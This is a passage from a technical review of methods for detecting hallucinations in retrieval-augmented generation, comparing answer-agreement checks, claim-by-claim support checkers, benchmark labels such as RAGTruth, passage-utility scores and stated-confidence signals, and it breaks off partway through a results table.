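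The researchers then looked at four detection scores, each calculated from a single version of the prompt. For each model, they averaged each score over right answers and over wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed across the 16 models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. With three datasets and four scores, this gave 12 comparisons of each kind. The scores differed significantly (p below 0.05) between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

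The exception was the SelfCheck score on Wiki-FACTOR, a test based on Wikipedia. This version of SelfCheck asks the model whether a statement is correct instead of resampling answers. It separated right from wrong answers (p = 0.001), but its difference between stable and unstable answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The exception disappeared when the researchers lowered the cut-off for stability from 80% to 70%.

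Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors find consistency, not correctness. Their results support the weaker claim that these scores track consistency more closely than correctness, because half of the comparisons also separated right from wrong answers. A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if it were due to chance alone, not how large the difference is, so we can't tell from these tests how many errors a detector would miss. The models were also old and had at most 30 billion parameters, and none of the four scores compared repeated free-form answers.

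### When retrieval turns a stable error into an unstable one

The same researchers added a keyword retriever and gave it ten paraphrases of each prompt. Retrieval increased the number of answers that were stable and right. It also made some stable errors unstable, because the retriever returned different documents for different paraphrases.

On Wiki-FACTOR with Llama3-8B-Instruct, paraphrasing changed the retrieved documents for 73% of questions with unstable answers, compared with 45% of those with stable errors and 27% of those with stable right answers. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the figures were 93%, 90% and 88%, so changes in the documents explain much less there. The researchers didn't check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and changes in meaning could account for some of the instability on both datasets.

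This instability can help a consistency check, although they treat it as a drawback of retrieval. In one example, the model without retrieval consistently chose a statement that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model then corrected its answer. The chance that two versions of the prompt would give the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45, so a check could now detect the mistakes the model still made.

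Retrieval can also lower agreement on a right answer. In another example, the model had consistently and correctly said that a boxing coach trained the Croatian national team. The prompt contained so little context that its paraphrases retrieved varied documents, some unrelated. Agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.49, so a consistency check would have raised a false alarm.

### Asking a second model

Models trained differently may not share misconceptions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made self-consistent errors. On the other 90.4%, comparing several answers from each model would usually show some disagreement, although Llama wasn't necessarily right.

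Their own detector doesn't generate any answers with the second model. It feeds the first model's answer into the second and trains a small classifier on the second model's internal states. If s₁ is the error score from a classifier on the first model and s₂ the one from the second, the combined score is

(1 − λ) s₁ + λ s₂

where the researchers choose λ, between 0 and 1, on validation data. For Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Even small second models helped a little. With answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.88. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, which means that the first model's internal states added nothing useful.

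Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, compare the answers themselves, so their method also works with models available only through an API. To see how much a score based on one model's own samples could improve, they first trained a neural network to predict errors from the entailment scores between the samples. The best existing formulas nearly matched it, so another formula for the same samples seems unlikely to help much.

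Their method draws ten answers from the first model and calculates the average distance between them. It then does one of three things:

- If the distance is below a lower threshold, it accepts the answer.
- If the distance is above an upper threshold, it flags the answer as a hallucination.
- If the distance is in between, it draws ten answers from a second model and calculates the average distance between the two models' answers. It flags the answer if this distance is too large.

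With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the second model, the comparison raised the AUROC by up to about 0.1 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. The system had to query the second model on 72% to 87% of the questions to get 95% of that gain.

The method saves money by skipping the second model when the first is very consistent, but that is also when self-consistent errors occur. Ten answers of "30 days" would pass at the first step. A team worried about these errors could lower the first threshold to zero, so that unanimous answers also go to the second model. That would remove much of the saving, because many correct answers are unanimous too.

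### When both models read the same page

Suppose the shop checks every answer against a second model, and the assistant has answered "30 days" ten times. If the second model also gets the old policy page, it will probably answer "30 days" ten times too, and the distance between the two sets of answers will be 0. If it answers without the page and gives "14 days" six times and "30 days" four times, 60 of the 100 pairs disagree and the distance is 0.6.

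Tan and colleagues found the 9.6% overlap in models answering from memory, where each model's mistakes depend on its own training. A misleading passage gives both models the same reason to be wrong. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues tested how that affects agreement between models, but Yigit-Sert's experiment in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) gives some idea.

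Yigit-Sert asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B 100 questions about common misconceptions and kept those that each model answered correctly without documents. The models then answered these questions again with three passages, some from Wikipedia and the others false but plausible text written by a language model. The table shows how often a model no longer answered correctly.

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
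|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 38% | 42% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 42% | 48% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 46% | 58% |
| Three false | 57% | 56% |

When all the passages were false, the much stronger model resisted them no better than the weaker one. The false passages don't account for all the right answers the models lost, because both lost around 40% even with passages from Wikipedia. An automatic search had picked the Wikipedia passages, which may have been incomplete or irrelevant.

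The wrong answers were also more assertive when the passages were false. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and the average for both models was about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. Because the scale stops at 2, the average with Wikipedia passages was at most about 0.4, so the models mostly hedged their errors with those passages and mostly stated them as fact with false ones.

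Yigit-Sert doesn't report whether the two models failed on the same questions or gave the same wrong answers. They probably often did, since both read the same false claims. For example, passages claiming that the human brain has 97 billion neurons led a model to answer 97 billion, although it had said 86 billion without them. A second model misled by those passages would probably also answer 97 billion.

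Misleading passages can also affect systems that generate an answer from each passage separately and keep the answer with the lowest entropy, because a false passage can produce the most certain answer. *LODESTAR* (2026) calls this the "confidently-wrong problem". It proposes using reinforcement learning to find a short instruction to place between the passage and the question, without changing the generator.

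Letting the second model answer without the passages would reveal the conflict over the number of neurons, which it may know from training. This would be less useful for the shop's refund period, because a guess might disagree with the current page as often as with the old one. To check that period, the second model needs different evidence about the shop.

### Voting after several searches

More searches might supply that evidence. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) proposes VOTE-RAG, in which several copies of a model each write a search query. The system pools all the retrieved passages. Several copies of the model then answer the question from the whole pool, and the system returns the most common answer.

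Xie and Sun tested a method that combines extra searches with a vote, using three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Compared with ordinary RAG, exact matches rose from 14.8% to 28.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 25.8% to 29.8% on HotpotQA. On the other four datasets, the change was between −1.0 and +1.3 percentage points. The two datasets with clear gains have questions that require combining several facts, so the extra searches probably helped more than the vote. Xie and Sun didn't test the searches and the vote separately, and they didn't test misleading passages.

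Voting works best when the voters make independent mistakes. If each of three voters is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong only 21.6% of the time. But if the mistakes come from a bad pool of passages that misleads all three together, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. In VOTE-RAG, every voter reads the same pool. If none of the three queries retrieves the shop's current policy page, all three voters will probably answer 30 days.

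If one query does find the current page, all three voters see both policies. They may pick the right one, but they may also all pick the wrong one for the same reason, such as the order of the pages. For detecting errors, it may be better to let each voter read only what its own search found, much as R2C lets a reworded query lead to a new answer. If two searches return the old page and one returns the current page, the votes would be 30, 30 and 14 days. The majority would still be wrong, but the shop's software could withhold the answer because the votes are split.

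This works only if at least one search reaches the current page. If the shop never put the new policy online, it would have to prevent the error outside the assistant, for instance by giving each policy page an expiry date and removing the page from the search index after that date.

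## Can consistency checks show whether an answer is supported by its sources?

Agreement among repeated answers doesn't show whether the retrieved passages support them, because a consistency check compares the answers only with each other. Testing for support requires a separate check that compares an answer with the passages, and an answer can pass either check while failing the other.

| What the retriever returns | Ten answers | Do the answers agree? | Does a passage support them? |
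|---|---|---|---|
| A page about delivery times | 30 days, ten times | Yes | No |
| Both policy pages | 14 days five times, 30 days five times | No | Yes, one page for each answer |
| Old policy page only | 30 days, ten times | Yes | Yes |

In the last row both checks pass, although the refund period is now 14 days.

Both comparisons are called consistency. Geissler and colleagues, for example, use "answer consistency" for agreement between an answer and the retrieved text. Anyone who sees a "consistency score" in a paper or product therefore has to find out which comparison produced it.

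### Checking an answer claim by claim

A model such as MiniCheck, which Soudani and colleagues used to correct uncertainty scores, can check a short answer like "14 days" in one step. Longer answers take more work. Suppose a customer asks about returning headphones, and the shop's assistant replies, "You have 14 days to return headphones. They must be unused, the shop pays the postage, and your refund arrives within three days."

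Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a checker that would handle this reply in four steps:

1. **Split the answer.** A language model turns each sentence into claims that make sense by themselves. It doesn't see the passages, so they can't influence how it words the claims.
2. **Check each claim against parts of the text.** Software cuts the retrieved text into overlapping chunks of 25 sentences. A judge model, GPT-4o mini by default, decides whether each chunk entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction in any chunk outweighs support elsewhere. If there is no contradiction, one supporting chunk is enough.
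3. **Check each claim against the whole text.** The judge reads everything the retriever returned, sometimes with a hint about which chunk to look at, and gives a final label with the sentences that justify it.
4. **Combine the labels.** A single claim that the text contradicts or doesn't mention is enough to flag the whole answer.

| Claim | Retrieved text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| You have 14 days to return headphones | "Headphones follow the standard refund period" and, on another page, "The standard period is 14 days" | Entailed |
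| The headphones must be unused | "We accept unused items only" | Entailed |
| The shop pays the postage | "Customers pay for return postage" | Contradicted |
| The refund arrives within three days | Nothing | Not in context |

RT4CHART would flag this answer and mark the two bad claims. RAGAS, another widely used checker, reports the share of supported claims, which is 0.5 here. That share can hide a serious error. An answer with 19 supported claims and one invented claim scores 0.95, even if the customer acts on the invented one.

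When both of the shop's policy pages are in the prompt, each page contradicts the other's number. Because contradictions outweigh support, RT4CHART's chunk-by-chunk step could mark both "14 days" and "30 days" as contradicted. A checker that only looks for a supporting passage would accept both.

### RAGTruth and its labels

Most tests of support checkers use the *RAGTruth* dataset (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains responses to 2,965 prompts. Six models answered each prompt once: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Of the 17,790 responses, 5,934 answer an everyday question from three web passages, 6,198 describe a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews, and 5,658 summarize a news article.

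Annotators marked the exact words that the source text didn't support. They labelled each span as either conflicting with the source or baseless (missing from it), and as either evident or subtle. They found at least one span in 43.1% of all responses and in 29.1% of the answers to questions, where baseless statements were much more common than conflicts. Two people labelled each response, and they agreed on 91.8% of responses as a whole but only 78.8% of spans.

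These labels show whether the source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If a model correctly names a local official whom the article doesn't mention, the name counts as a hallucination. The dataset also tags such spans as possibly true, so researchers can exclude them.

Later work suggests that the annotators missed many errors. Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ is a relabelled set of 408 responses, in which the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, according to Yu and colleagues. The tenfold increase probably reflects a stricter standard as well as missed errors.

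Yu and colleagues also relabelled the full RAGTruth test set of 2,675 responses as RAGTruth-Enhance and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels had marked. They used a language model to find 1,546 responses where its label differed from the original, and two of the researchers then reviewed these by hand. When a checker flags a real hallucination that the original labels missed, the flag counts as a false alarm, so published precision figures on RAGTruth may be too low.

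The dataset has other limits. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that each response is a single random draw, so a label doesn't show whether the model would usually make that mistake. It also warns that quirks of the data may correlate with the labels, so a trained detector could learn those quirks instead of how to recognize hallucinations. The source texts are also short. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAGTruth's questions average about 1,300 characters, compared with 9,300 in the paper's own dataset, TRIVIA+.

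RAGTruth does at least contain errors that models made without being told to. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on a dataset for which researchers had told a model to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, where the errors arose naturally. RAGTruth also remains in use because, according to *CORTEX* (2026), it appears to be the only public RAG dataset with human labels detailed enough to test detection word by word.

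### Which check finds unsupported statements?

Yu and colleagues tested both kinds of check on the relabelled data. SelfCheckGPT compared each answer with ten other answers generated from the same passages, while the other methods in the table compared the answer with the passages. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an unsupported statement, and recall is the share of answers containing an unsupported statement that the method flags.

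| Method | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth++ | Precision, RAGTruth-Enhance | Recall, RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.84 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| LettuceDetect (marks unsupported words) | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Vectara's checker | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| RT4CHART | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

SelfCheckGPT missed at least 83% of the answers with unsupported statements. Some of these misses came from the cut-off, since perfect precision on the larger set suggests that a lower cut-off would have caught more. In Niu and colleagues' original test, which used three extra answers and checked one sentence at a time, SelfCheckGPT found 72% of the bad responses, but half of its flags were wrong.

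AUROC avoids the problem of choosing a cut-off. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report it for RAG answers from RAGTruth, HotpotQA and DelucionQA, a set of questions about car manuals. They ran the detectors with Qwen2.5-7B and with Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Averaged over the datasets, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy scored 0.64 to 0.67, while RAGAS and a similar claim checker, RefChecker, scored 0.73 to 0.77. RAGTruth contains no answers by Qwen, so the extra samples in the Qwen test may have come from a different model than the answer being checked. But the gap was about as large with the Llama models, which wrote some of RAGTruth's answers.

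Jia and colleagues' own method scored 0.80 to 0.88. It searches the passages for each name, number and noun phrase in the answer, then alters the passages slightly to see whether the match survives. The researchers use the results to train a model that marks unsupported items. The alterations should expose accidental matches, such as a "30 days" that refers to a warranty. But one alteration removes the text that best supports the item, so a genuine fact that appears only once, like the 14 days on the current policy page, could fail that test.

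Simpler support checks can also work well. Chen and colleagues found that asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive with specialized detectors. On RAGTruth++, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the passages and the answer in a single prompt and got an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 using all of RT4CHART's steps. The steps helped much more with locating the errors, raising the F1 score for marking the right words from 0.08 to 0.40.

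### How support checks go wrong

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning. If "14 days, if the item is unopened" becomes "you have 14 days" and "the item is unopened", the first claim has lost its condition and the second is a statement the assistant never made. A split can also hide an error. In one RAGTruth example, according to the source, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The response recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". If the split kept the dates but dropped the purpose, the resulting claim would pass the check despite the error in the original response.

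RT4CHART instructs its splitting model to keep conditions, negations and quantities. Splitting one sentence at a time caught more bad answers to questions than splitting the whole answer (recall of 0.89 versus 0.83), but caused slightly more false alarms.

A checker can also miss support that is spread across several passages. The 14-day refund period for headphones is not in any single sentence of the shop's pages, so a checker that reads the two pages separately would find no support for it. Yu and colleagues' tests fit this explanation, since precision fell from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.68 when they cut the chunks from 25 sentences to 15.

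The check against the whole text should remove the flags from such claims, but its overall effect was to raise recall, from 0.66 to 0.72 on RAGTruth++ and from 0.88 to 0.92 on RAGTruth-Enhance, while precision fell slightly on both. Removing flags cannot raise recall, so the increase must come from claims that looked supported in one chunk but failed once the judge had read the rest.

The results also depend on which model is the judge. With GLM-4.7 in place of GPT-4o mini, RT4CHART caught at least 98% of the bad answers on both datasets, but a third of its flags on RAGTruth-Enhance were false alarms, up from 22%.

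### When similar wording hides an error

Some methods measure how similar the answer's wording is to the passages, which takes less compute than running a judge model. But "the refund period is 14 days" and "the refund period is 30 days" share nearly every word and contradict each other, so similar wording is weak evidence that a passage supports an answer.

Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a method of this kind on 5,767 question-answering responses from RAGTruth. The method builds a graph whose nodes are the question, each passage and each longer sentence of the answer, and links two nodes if the similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.4. An answer scores high if its sentences link to many passages and low if they have no links.

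For the three Llama 2 models, supported answers scored slightly higher on average than unsupported ones, as intended. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, the unsupported answers scored higher. According to Shen, this is because Llama's invented details tend to drift from the passages, while GPT's stay close to their wording. When asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys, GPT-4 added an unsupported step but still got the maximum score of 1, because its answer closely followed the passages. A Llama model mentioned a SIM card that wasn't in its passages and got the lowest possible score.

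The examples are plausible, but the evidence for a split between model families is weak. The average differences were at most 0.04 on a scale from −0.33 to 1, and five of the six AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.54. The exception was GPT-3.5 at 0.24, but GPT models rarely made unsupported statements. At the full dataset's rates, the test set would contain only about 11 answers with such statements from GPT-3.5 and six from GPT-4.

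The reversal also depends on the cut-off for drawing a link. With a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7, supported answers had the higher average for all six models, and most of the differences were larger. Shen treats 0.4 as the best setting because it shows the split most clearly. A team building a detector would have reason to try a higher cut-off, but with any cut-off it would need to test the score on answers from its own generator.

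### Testing the checker with altered claims

A judge model can also give the wrong verdict because of how a claim is phrased. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) tests the judge's consistency by having a language model rewrite each claim several times with synonyms and several times with antonyms or negations. If the passages support the original claim, the judge should accept the synonym versions and reject the antonym or negated versions.

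The judge answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each version. A correct verdict adds a penalty of 0, the opposite verdict adds 1, and "not sure" adds 0.5. With N versions of each kind, a claim's score is

S = (sum of the 2N penalties) / 2N

The answer's score is the highest S among its claims, not their average, so one bad claim is enough to make the score high. The researchers set the threshold for flagging an answer at 0.5.

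For the claim "the refund period is 14 days", a synonym version is "customers have two weeks to get their money back" and an antonym version is "the refund period is not 14 days". If the current policy page is in the prompt, the judge should return yes for the synonym version and no for the antonym version, which gives a score of 0. If its verdict on the synonym version is uncertain, the score rises to 0.25. The claim "the refund period is 30 days" should score 1 because the page contradicts it.

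If the only page available is the one about delivery times, the right verdict on every version is "not sure", which gives a score of exactly 0.5. Whether MetaRAG then flags the claim depends on whether a score must reach the threshold or exceed it, and the paper describes the rule both ways. This isn't rare, since baseless statements were the main problem in RAGTruth's answers to questions.

Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG on 67 answers that a chatbot at Forvia, a car-parts company, gave from 23 internal documents. Annotators had found unsupported content in 31 of them. The best of the settings that the researchers repeated averaged an F1 score of 0.94 over five runs, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.96. It used five synonyms, five antonyms and four judge models, which gave 40 verdicts per claim. A setting with GPT-4.1 as the only judge reached nearly the same F1 score with ten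 verdicts per claim.

These results are hard to generalize. The dataset is proprietary, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test, and a single answer changes recall by three percentage points. The researchers also chose the best of 26 settings on the same 67 answers, which tends to overstate how well that setting works. They did not test a judge that reads the unaltered claims, so the benefit of the rewriting is unknown. Yu and colleagues got much less encouraging results with MetaQA, the method MetaRAG builds on. When they adapted it to check answers against passages, it found only 22% of the bad answers on RAGTruth++ and 10% on RAGTruth-Enhance.

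### When an unsupported claim is true

Support checkers count any claim that the passages don't back as a failure. Yu and colleagues defend this rule for cases where the documents are the authority. For instance, whether a subscription includes priority email support depends on the company's current terms, not on what a model learned in training. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a true statement shouldn't count as a hallucination just because the retriever didn't find a source for it. The stricter rule suits questions about the subscription, but not necessarily a general-knowledge assistant.

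Their method, FRANQ, estimates truth by scoring supported and unsupported claims in different ways:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + (1 − P(supported)) × P(true if unsupported)

A small model called AlignScore estimates P(supported). For short answers, FRANQ estimates the chance that an answer is true from semantic entropy if the answer is supported, and from the eigenvalue score if it is not. For long answers, it uses the probability that the generator assigns to the claim's words, calculated with the passages in the prompt for supported claims and without them for unsupported ones. The researchers convert these scores into probabilities using answers they had already graded, separately for supported and unsupported claims. About 120 graded examples were enough for short answers.

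Suppose the assistant answers "14 days" from the page about delivery times. If P(supported) is 0.1 and the other two chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. A support check alone would score the answer at 0.1.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with five Wikipedia passages per question. They graded each answer on whether it was true, regardless of whether the passages supported it. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve for finding false answers, where higher is better. Like semantic entropy, the degree score measures agreement among samples.

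| Generator | Support alone (AlignScore) | Semantic entropy | Degree score | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Llama 8B | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

For three of the four models, agreement among answers was much better than support at finding false answers. In Jia and colleagues' tests, where the labels recorded support, passage-based checks did better. The models and questions also differed, but one would expect this reversal when the grading changes from support to truth. FRANQ scored highest for every model, though it beat the degree score by at most 0.03.

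FRANQ's advantage was less consistent on long answers. The researchers split answers to 76 questions into claims, labelled the claims with a model that could search the web, and manually reviewed those it hadn't labelled true. The version of FRANQ with separate conversions was the best method for Llama 3B and Falcon 3B. For Llama 8B, a simple measure of token entropy found false claims better than any version of FRANQ.

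Fadeeva and colleagues also tested what happens when passages are false, as the shop's old policy page is. They had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with wrong dates, names or places. With Llama 3B, withholding the answers that AlignScore rated lowest was then no better than withholding answers at random. FRANQ still did well, but only after the researchers stopped scoring supported answers by semantic entropy and used the probability that the model assigned to the answer without seeing the passages.

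That change helps only when the model knows the subject from training, and it probably doesn't know the shop's refund period. With the usual method, if "30 days" has a P(supported) of 0.95 based on the old page and the other two chances are 0.9 and 0.3, FRANQ gives the outdated answer a score of 0.87.

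## How does answer agreement compare with other confidence signals?

A team can measure answer agreement for any generator it can query, because the check uses only the text of the answers. The drawback is that the generator must write several answers to each question. Other signals need only one answer, or none, but most depend on something the team may not have, such as access to the generator's internal state or a set of graded answers.

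| Signal | How it works | Access to the generator | Graded answers for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Compares several answers | Text only | No |
| Token probability | Averages how probable each word of one answer was | Token probabilities | No |
| Self-assessment | Shows the model its answer and takes the probability of the reply "true" | Token probabilities | A few examples, in some versions |
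| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | Text only | No |
| Internal-state classifier | Predicts errors from the numbers inside the network | Full access | Usually |
| Passage utility | Predicts from the question and passages whether the generator will answer correctly | Text only | Yes |

### Scoring the passages instead of the answer

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, developed passage utility for RAG systems. To create training data, they give the generator a question with one passage at a time and record its answer. A large judge model decides whether the answer is correct (a = 1) or not (a = 0), and an entailment model estimates from 0 to 1 how well the passage supports it (e). The utility of the passage is the average:

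utility = (a + e) / 2

For the shop's refund question, it might work out like this:

| Passage | Answer from that passage alone | a | e | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy page | 14 days | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Page about delivery times | 14 days | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Old policy page | 30 days | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Page about delivery times | 30 days | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A small model with 110 million parameters then learns to predict utility from the question and passage, without the answer. If passage i is more useful than passage j for the same question, and u_i and u_j are their predicted scores, part of the training penalty is

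max(0, m − (u_i − u_j))

This is zero once the better passage leads by a margin of at least m. A second part trains the score to predict whether the answer will be correct.

When a user asks a question, the small model scores each retrieved passage, and the system uses the highest score as its confidence. In one example, asked who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba, the small model gave 2.77 to a passage naming Linda Davis and −0.10 to one about Patti LaBelle's version. Gemma2-9B answered correctly from the first passage and incorrectly from the second. The scores aren't probabilities, so a system would have to convert them to probabilities before showing them to users.

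Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested four generators with five Wikipedia passages per question. They used Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions, SQuAD, PopQA and RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that don't exist. The table shows the average AUROC over the six datasets. Semantic entropy and self-assessment each used ten samples.

| Method | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
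|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Self-assessment | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Passage utility | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Passage utility beat semantic entropy in 23 of the 24 combinations of generator and dataset and tied in the other. Its biggest advantage was on RefuNQ, where its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.81, against 0.58 to 0.61 for semantic entropy. One RefuNQ question is about who does the voice-over in "the Requirtion", a film that doesn't exist. A generator may invent a name and repeat it, but the retriever can't find a page about the film, and the mismatch between the question and the passages can be detected without looking at any answers.

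Self-assessment came closer to matching passage utility and beat it in five of the 24 combinations, most clearly on TriviaQA with Llama (0.88 against 0.82). With only 400 test questions per dataset, gaps of two or three hundredths could easily be due to chance.

### Where the best passage misleads

Taking the highest score can fail when an answer needs two passages, as the shop's 14-day limit for headphones does. Neither passage is useful alone, so the predictor may give both a low score even though the generator can answer from the pair. On HotpotQA, self-assessment had a higher AUROC than passage utility for three of the four generators. However, only 13 of 500 questions needed more than one passage when Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata supplied the passages known to contain the evidence, even though the dataset has a reputation for such questions.

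The reverse was more common. In 12% to 15% of cases, the generator answered correctly from at least one passage alone but wrongly when given all five. If the shop's retriever returns both policy pages, the current page can get a high score even though the generator takes "30 days" from the old one. Passage utility would give "14 days" and "30 days" the same confidence because it ignores the answer. Repeated samples might reveal the conflict, so a system with conflicting documents could benefit from both signals.

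When the retriever returns only the old page, passage utility has an advantage over agreement and support checks because its predictor can learn to give that page a low score if the training data includes wrong answers from it. But a predictor trained while the limit was still 30 days would have learned to give the page a high score, so the shop would need newly graded answers after every policy change.

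Most of the predictor's performance came from training on whether answers were correct. Training on correctness alone, without the ranking penalty, reached an average AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80 on development data for the three smaller generators, compared with 0.80 to 0.81 for the full method. Ranking passages only by how well they supported the answer, while still training on correctness, lowered the average to between 0.71 and 0.73. These results need caution because the same model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, graded both the training and the test answers. A predictor trained on its grades could learn its mistakes and score higher for repeating them.

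### Asking the model how sure it is

Self-assessment can combine self-criticism with answer agreement. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata showed the generator 20 worked examples and the ten sampled answers before asking whether the main answer was true. Their version takes more computation than semantic entropy's ten samples alone.

Liu and colleagues tested a plainer version, which divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". With passages retrieved by Contriever, its average AUROC over four datasets was 0.44 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing, 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.56 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and 0.64 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The elaborate version had reached 0.78 for Llama, but the datasets differ, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Cherif, by contrast, found that self-evaluation beat agreement among claims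 by 0.688 to 0.638 in smaller models.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires no token probabilities, so this method suits models behind an API. Liu and colleagues use expected calibration error to measure how far the stated percentages are from actual accuracy. They sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the model states 90% confidence in every answer and half are right, the error is 0.4.

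With real retrieved passages, the average error ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 across four open models and two retrievers. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, so the percentages were also poor at ranking answers. Asking three times and averaging the percentages for the most common answer didn't help when the passages came from Contriever. Training on Liu and colleagues' rules for noisy passages raised Llama's AUROC in that setting from 0.62 to 0.81, but the 8-billion-parameter R1 model stayed at about 0.68.

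One cause is that models tend to state nearly the same high confidence for every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, when simply asked for a percentage, instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Such scores can do little to rank right answers above wrong ones. For example, suppose 60% of answers are right, and 90% of answers get the same high confidence. Even if the 10% with lower confidence are all wrong, the AUROC is only 0.625, because most wrong answers tie with the right ones.

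*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces overconfidence to a small group of components that raise stated confidence without tracking whether the answer is right. Adjusting ten of them greatly improved calibration. Stated confidence can also change when the reasoning doesn't. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers placed the same partial reasoning in different contexts, and confidence in it was lower on average in the plain context than in the altered ones. This is a concern for RAG because the surrounding text changes with every search, although the altered contexts in the experiment weren't necessarily retrieved passages.

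### Predicting disagreement from one answer

An internal-state classifier uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer produces for every token, without asking the model anything. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple linear classifier on these numbers to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training still requires repeated samples, but no correctness grades. Once trained, the classifier needs a single pass, and one version makes its prediction before the model starts writing.

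Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared this shortcut, which avoids sampling, with real semantic entropy and with a classifier trained on graded answers. The shortcut scored lowest. Its average AUROC on TriviaQA, over four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, was 0.745, compared with 0.826 for semantic entropy and 0.801 for the classifier.

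Unlike the other two methods, the correctness classifier can catch self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer. Even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would rate these errors as safe. For Qwen3-4B, many right and wrong answers had zero entropy, but the correctness classifier often gave the wrong ones a higher risk. Its AUROC for that model was 0.888, against 0.844 for semantic entropy. For Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy did better, with 0.884 against 0.813. Combining the two scores improved results in most tests.

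These were questions about general or medical knowledge. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including RAGTruth's prompts with source documents. Four models wrote new answers, and GPT-4o mini graded them. The sampling methods used five samples. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states and graded answers, while MIND is trained on hidden states without the grades.

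| AUROC on RAGTruth | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
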